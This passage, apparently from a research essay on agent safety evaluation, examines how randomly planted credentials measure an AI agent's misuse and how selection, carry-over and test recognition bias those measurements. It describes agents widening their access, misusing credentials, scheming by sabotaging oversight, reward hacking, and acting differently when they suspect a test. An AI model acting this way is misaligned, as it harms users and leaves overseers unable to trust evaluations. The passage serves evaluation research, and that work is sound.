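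So far the gap between 17% and 80% is ordinary selection, because the plan is part of the history and the agent creates opportunities where it has a plan. But the assumption that a placed token works just like a found one may also fail. The notation Y(1) treats every opportunity as the same treatment, and there are really two:

Y(placed) = what the agent would do if someone else put the credential in view

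Y(made) = what the agent would do if it had brought the credential into view itself

An agent may respond differently to an opportunity placed at random than to one it creates itself, even at the same point in the same session. If a server prints a token the agent didn't ask for, the agent may assume it has permission to use the token, which would raise uptake, or suspect a trap, which would lower it. An agent that has worked through several directories to get a token already has a purpose for it. That purpose may be harmless. For example, an agent searching for leaked credentials in order to report them would create many opportunities and take none.

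An evaluator could separate the two explanations by copying sessions at the moment the agent forms its plan, before it starts searching. In some copies, a token would appear at once, while in the others the agent would search for one itself. Since the plan is the same in both sets, a difference in uptake would come from how the token arrived and what the agent did to get it. The evaluator would have to keep the copies in which the agent gives up or finds nothing, or the comparison would select on the agent's search.

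*AutoHoney* (2026) gives some evidence that a model's prior goal changes how it responds to an opportunity that somebody else placed. The paper describes an automated pipeline that creates honeypots, which are realistic opportunities to pursue a misaligned goal, and puts them into four production codebases rather than artificial test settings. The researchers gave the models conflicting goals through standing instructions, planted documentation or cues in the code. They then looked for scheming, which means covertly acting on such a goal, for instance by sabotaging an oversight mechanism while claiming to tidy up code.

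Having a goal strongly predicted scheming, as did the intensity of the threat and the scope of the task. Urgency had little effect. The content of the goal mattered less than whether the model had one, and models schemed substantially even for a goal as arbitrary as promoting mechanical pencils. An evaluator who gives an agent opportunities it has no use for could therefore measure a low rate that is a poor guide to how the same agent would act with a goal they served. The researchers supplied the goals, so the results don't show how often agents acquire them unprompted, and a goal in the instructions may affect an agent differently from a plan it formed itself.

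When the plan is supplied as part of the history, the model may not treat it as its own. Some evaluations give a model a transcript in which it has apparently begun a seriously misaligned plan, and test whether it continues. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 about the earlier turns in such transcripts, it said in 88% of cases that it hadn't written them. They had no comparable misconduct that the model had actually produced, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly deny having written such turns. Its answers may have depended on what the turns contained as much as on who wrote them. Still, a model that stops because it regards the plan as someone else's may not stop when the plan is its own, and Wang and colleagues warn that developers could overestimate how well aligned their models are.

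### The harm in creating opportunities

A power-seeking agent does some of its damage by creating opportunities that would not otherwise exist. Random placement deliberately removes the agent's influence over which opportunities arise, so it works well for studying how the agent responds to them but poorly for estimating total harm.

C and D respond alike and differ only in how often they widen their access. In 1,000 ordinary sessions, C meets 68 opportunities and misuses about 10 credentials, while D meets 164 opportunities, 150 of them in sessions where it had widened its access, and misuses about 30.

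| | Agent C | Agent D | Ratio D to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake on shared histories (10% widened) | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1 |
| Random-placement rate in own sessions | 2.9% | 6.7% | 2.3 |
| Incident rate | 1.0% | 3.0% | 3.0 |

D does three times the harm, but testing the agents on shared histories, the fairest way to compare their responses, shows no difference between them. Random placement in each agent's own sessions captures part of the difference in harm because more of D's placements land in sessions with widened access. It misses the rest because D's widened access also makes opportunities more common.

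A full estimate has to include how often opportunities arise under the agent's own behaviour and how often the agent takes those particular opportunities:

P(misuse) = P(O = 1) × P(Y = 1 | O = 1)

For C this is 6.8% × 15.0% = 1.0%. The log rate, 15.0%, is the correct second factor here. Using the random-placement rate instead gives 6.8% × 2.9% = 0.2%, about a fifth of the true figure. An evaluator who has worked to get an unbiased measure of uptake could easily make this mistake.

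Random placement can contribute to the estimate if the evaluator breaks it down by kind of history, h:

P(misuse) = Σ P(h) × P(O = 1 | h) × P(Y = 1 | O = 1, h)

C's result is 10% × 50% × 20% + 90% × 2% × 1%, or 1.0% again. The first two factors in each product have to come from running the agent undisturbed. The third can come from placements, which helps where the log has few natural opportunities, as in C's ordinary sessions. Using placements this way assumes that, within each kind of history, the agent treats a placed credential like one it found. If the agent has a plan that the categories don't capture, the result will be too low.

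The expected loss also depends on severity and on what the agent leaves behind. D would see a credential without using it in about 120 widened sessions, compared with 40 for C. If the agent copies those credentials into its notes, someone else can use them, and a formula that counts only the agent's own misuse in the same session will leave out the resulting loss.

Before release, a new agent has no deployment log to supply the first two factors. Simulations that continue an older model's conversations use that model's histories, and Williams and colleagues' method regenerates only one response. They report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. That is reassuring for chat, but creating an opportunity in a coding session can take dozens of steps, so a single regenerated response would rarely show it. Simulations can also miss rare disasters,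 since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones.

### Carry-over between placements

An agent that has seen one placed credential may respond differently to the next. Statisticians call this carry-over, and *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes it as interference across time, in which an earlier treatment affects a later outcome.

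Suppose an evaluator makes two random draws per session. At the second draw, the agent would use a credential 3% of the time if it had seen none before and 13% if it had, say because nobody objected to the first. The rate at the second draw then depends on how often the evaluator places credentials:

| Chance of a placement at each draw | Rate at the second draw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 5.0% |
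| 50% | 8.0% |

The draws are random in all three rows, and each rate is an unbiased estimate for its own design. If real opportunities are rare, the deployer wants the rate for a design like the one in the first row, which takes the longest to measure. Carry-over could also lower the rate, for example if the first credential led the user to warn the agent.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in switchback experiments, which switch an entire market between two policies. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, use the example of a ride-hailing company that sets its fare at random to $2.00 or $2.20 a mile for each block of 1,000 requests. When the fare changes, drivers are still in the places they went under the old fare. Liu and Zhong assume that this carry-over lasts at most m periods and leave out the first m periods of each stretch they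 analyse. They test the assumption by checking whether fares more than m periods back still affect outcomes, starting with the smallest m and increasing it until they no longer detect an effect. The values they reject give a lower bound on how long carry-over lasts.

An evaluator could run the same test on an agent, with steps in place of requests, but waiting is less likely to work because a credential may remain in the text the model receives until the session ends, and notes can carry it into the next session. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) makes the related point that, in people, a gap between treatments, called a washout period, can let a direct effect fade but may not undo lasting changes that the first treatment caused. Similarly, if a first credential led the agent to widen its access, that wider access will remain after the credential has dropped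 out of the transcript.

Unlike a city or a patient, an agent can be restarted from a clean copy. Limiting each session to one placement, with fresh files and no notes from earlier sessions, prevents carry-over between placements. This requires more sessions: at least one for each of the roughly 1,100 placements needed for a standard error of half a percentage point. It also cannot show how an agent with persistent memory responds to repeated opportunities for risky actions, which some deployers will want to know.

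A treatment can also affect behavior before it starts. Liu and Zhong call this anticipation and give the example of a rider who declines a trip because the company has announced a lower fare for the next time block. Similarly, an agent that reads a memo about credentials to be planted next week could start treating every credential as a possible plant.

### Recognising a test

An agent may suspect, without being told, that a credential appearing at a convenient moment is a test. Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI report that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations (*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, 2026). Random placement doesn't prevent this effect, because the placed credential itself causes the suspicion, after the draw.

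Suppose C recognises half of the placements in widened sessions as tests, recognises none in ordinary ones, and never uses a credential it believes to be planted. Of 200 placements, it would misuse 2 in widened sessions and 1.8 in ordinary ones, so its measured rate would be 1.9% instead of 2.9%. Discarding the ten recognised placements would raise the measured rate only to 2.0% (3.8 / 190). The discarded placements all come from the sessions where C is most likely to misuse a credential, so removing them again selects on the agent's behaviour.

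Conventional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. These results show what a model can detect when asked, but it may not consider whether it is being tested when no one prompts it to. In a suite of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment evaluation in its reasoning in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% in real use.

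The simulated conversations are encouraging for random placement in real sessions because real sessions have the same natural context. But Williams and colleagues planted nothing in the simulated conversations. A credential inserted into a command's output is an extra cue that could reveal the test, and an evaluator would have to measure how often it does.

Making a test more realistic doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases for tests of reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. The auditor's transcripts passed for real use more often, with the average "realism win rate" rising from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of hacking did not change significantly. Recognising that they were being tested may have had little influence on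 whether models hacked in these tests, or the improved transcripts may still have been too easy to identify as tests for that influence to disappear.

In *AutoHoney*, models that recognised the evaluation typically schemed less, though some took the honeypot anyway. These exceptions make it less safe to treat the measured rate as a minimum, which would be justified if recognition only ever suppressed risky actions. A model that knows it is being tested might take an opportunity because it would have done so in any case, or because it believes that nothing real is at stake. In the second case, the measured rate would be too high.
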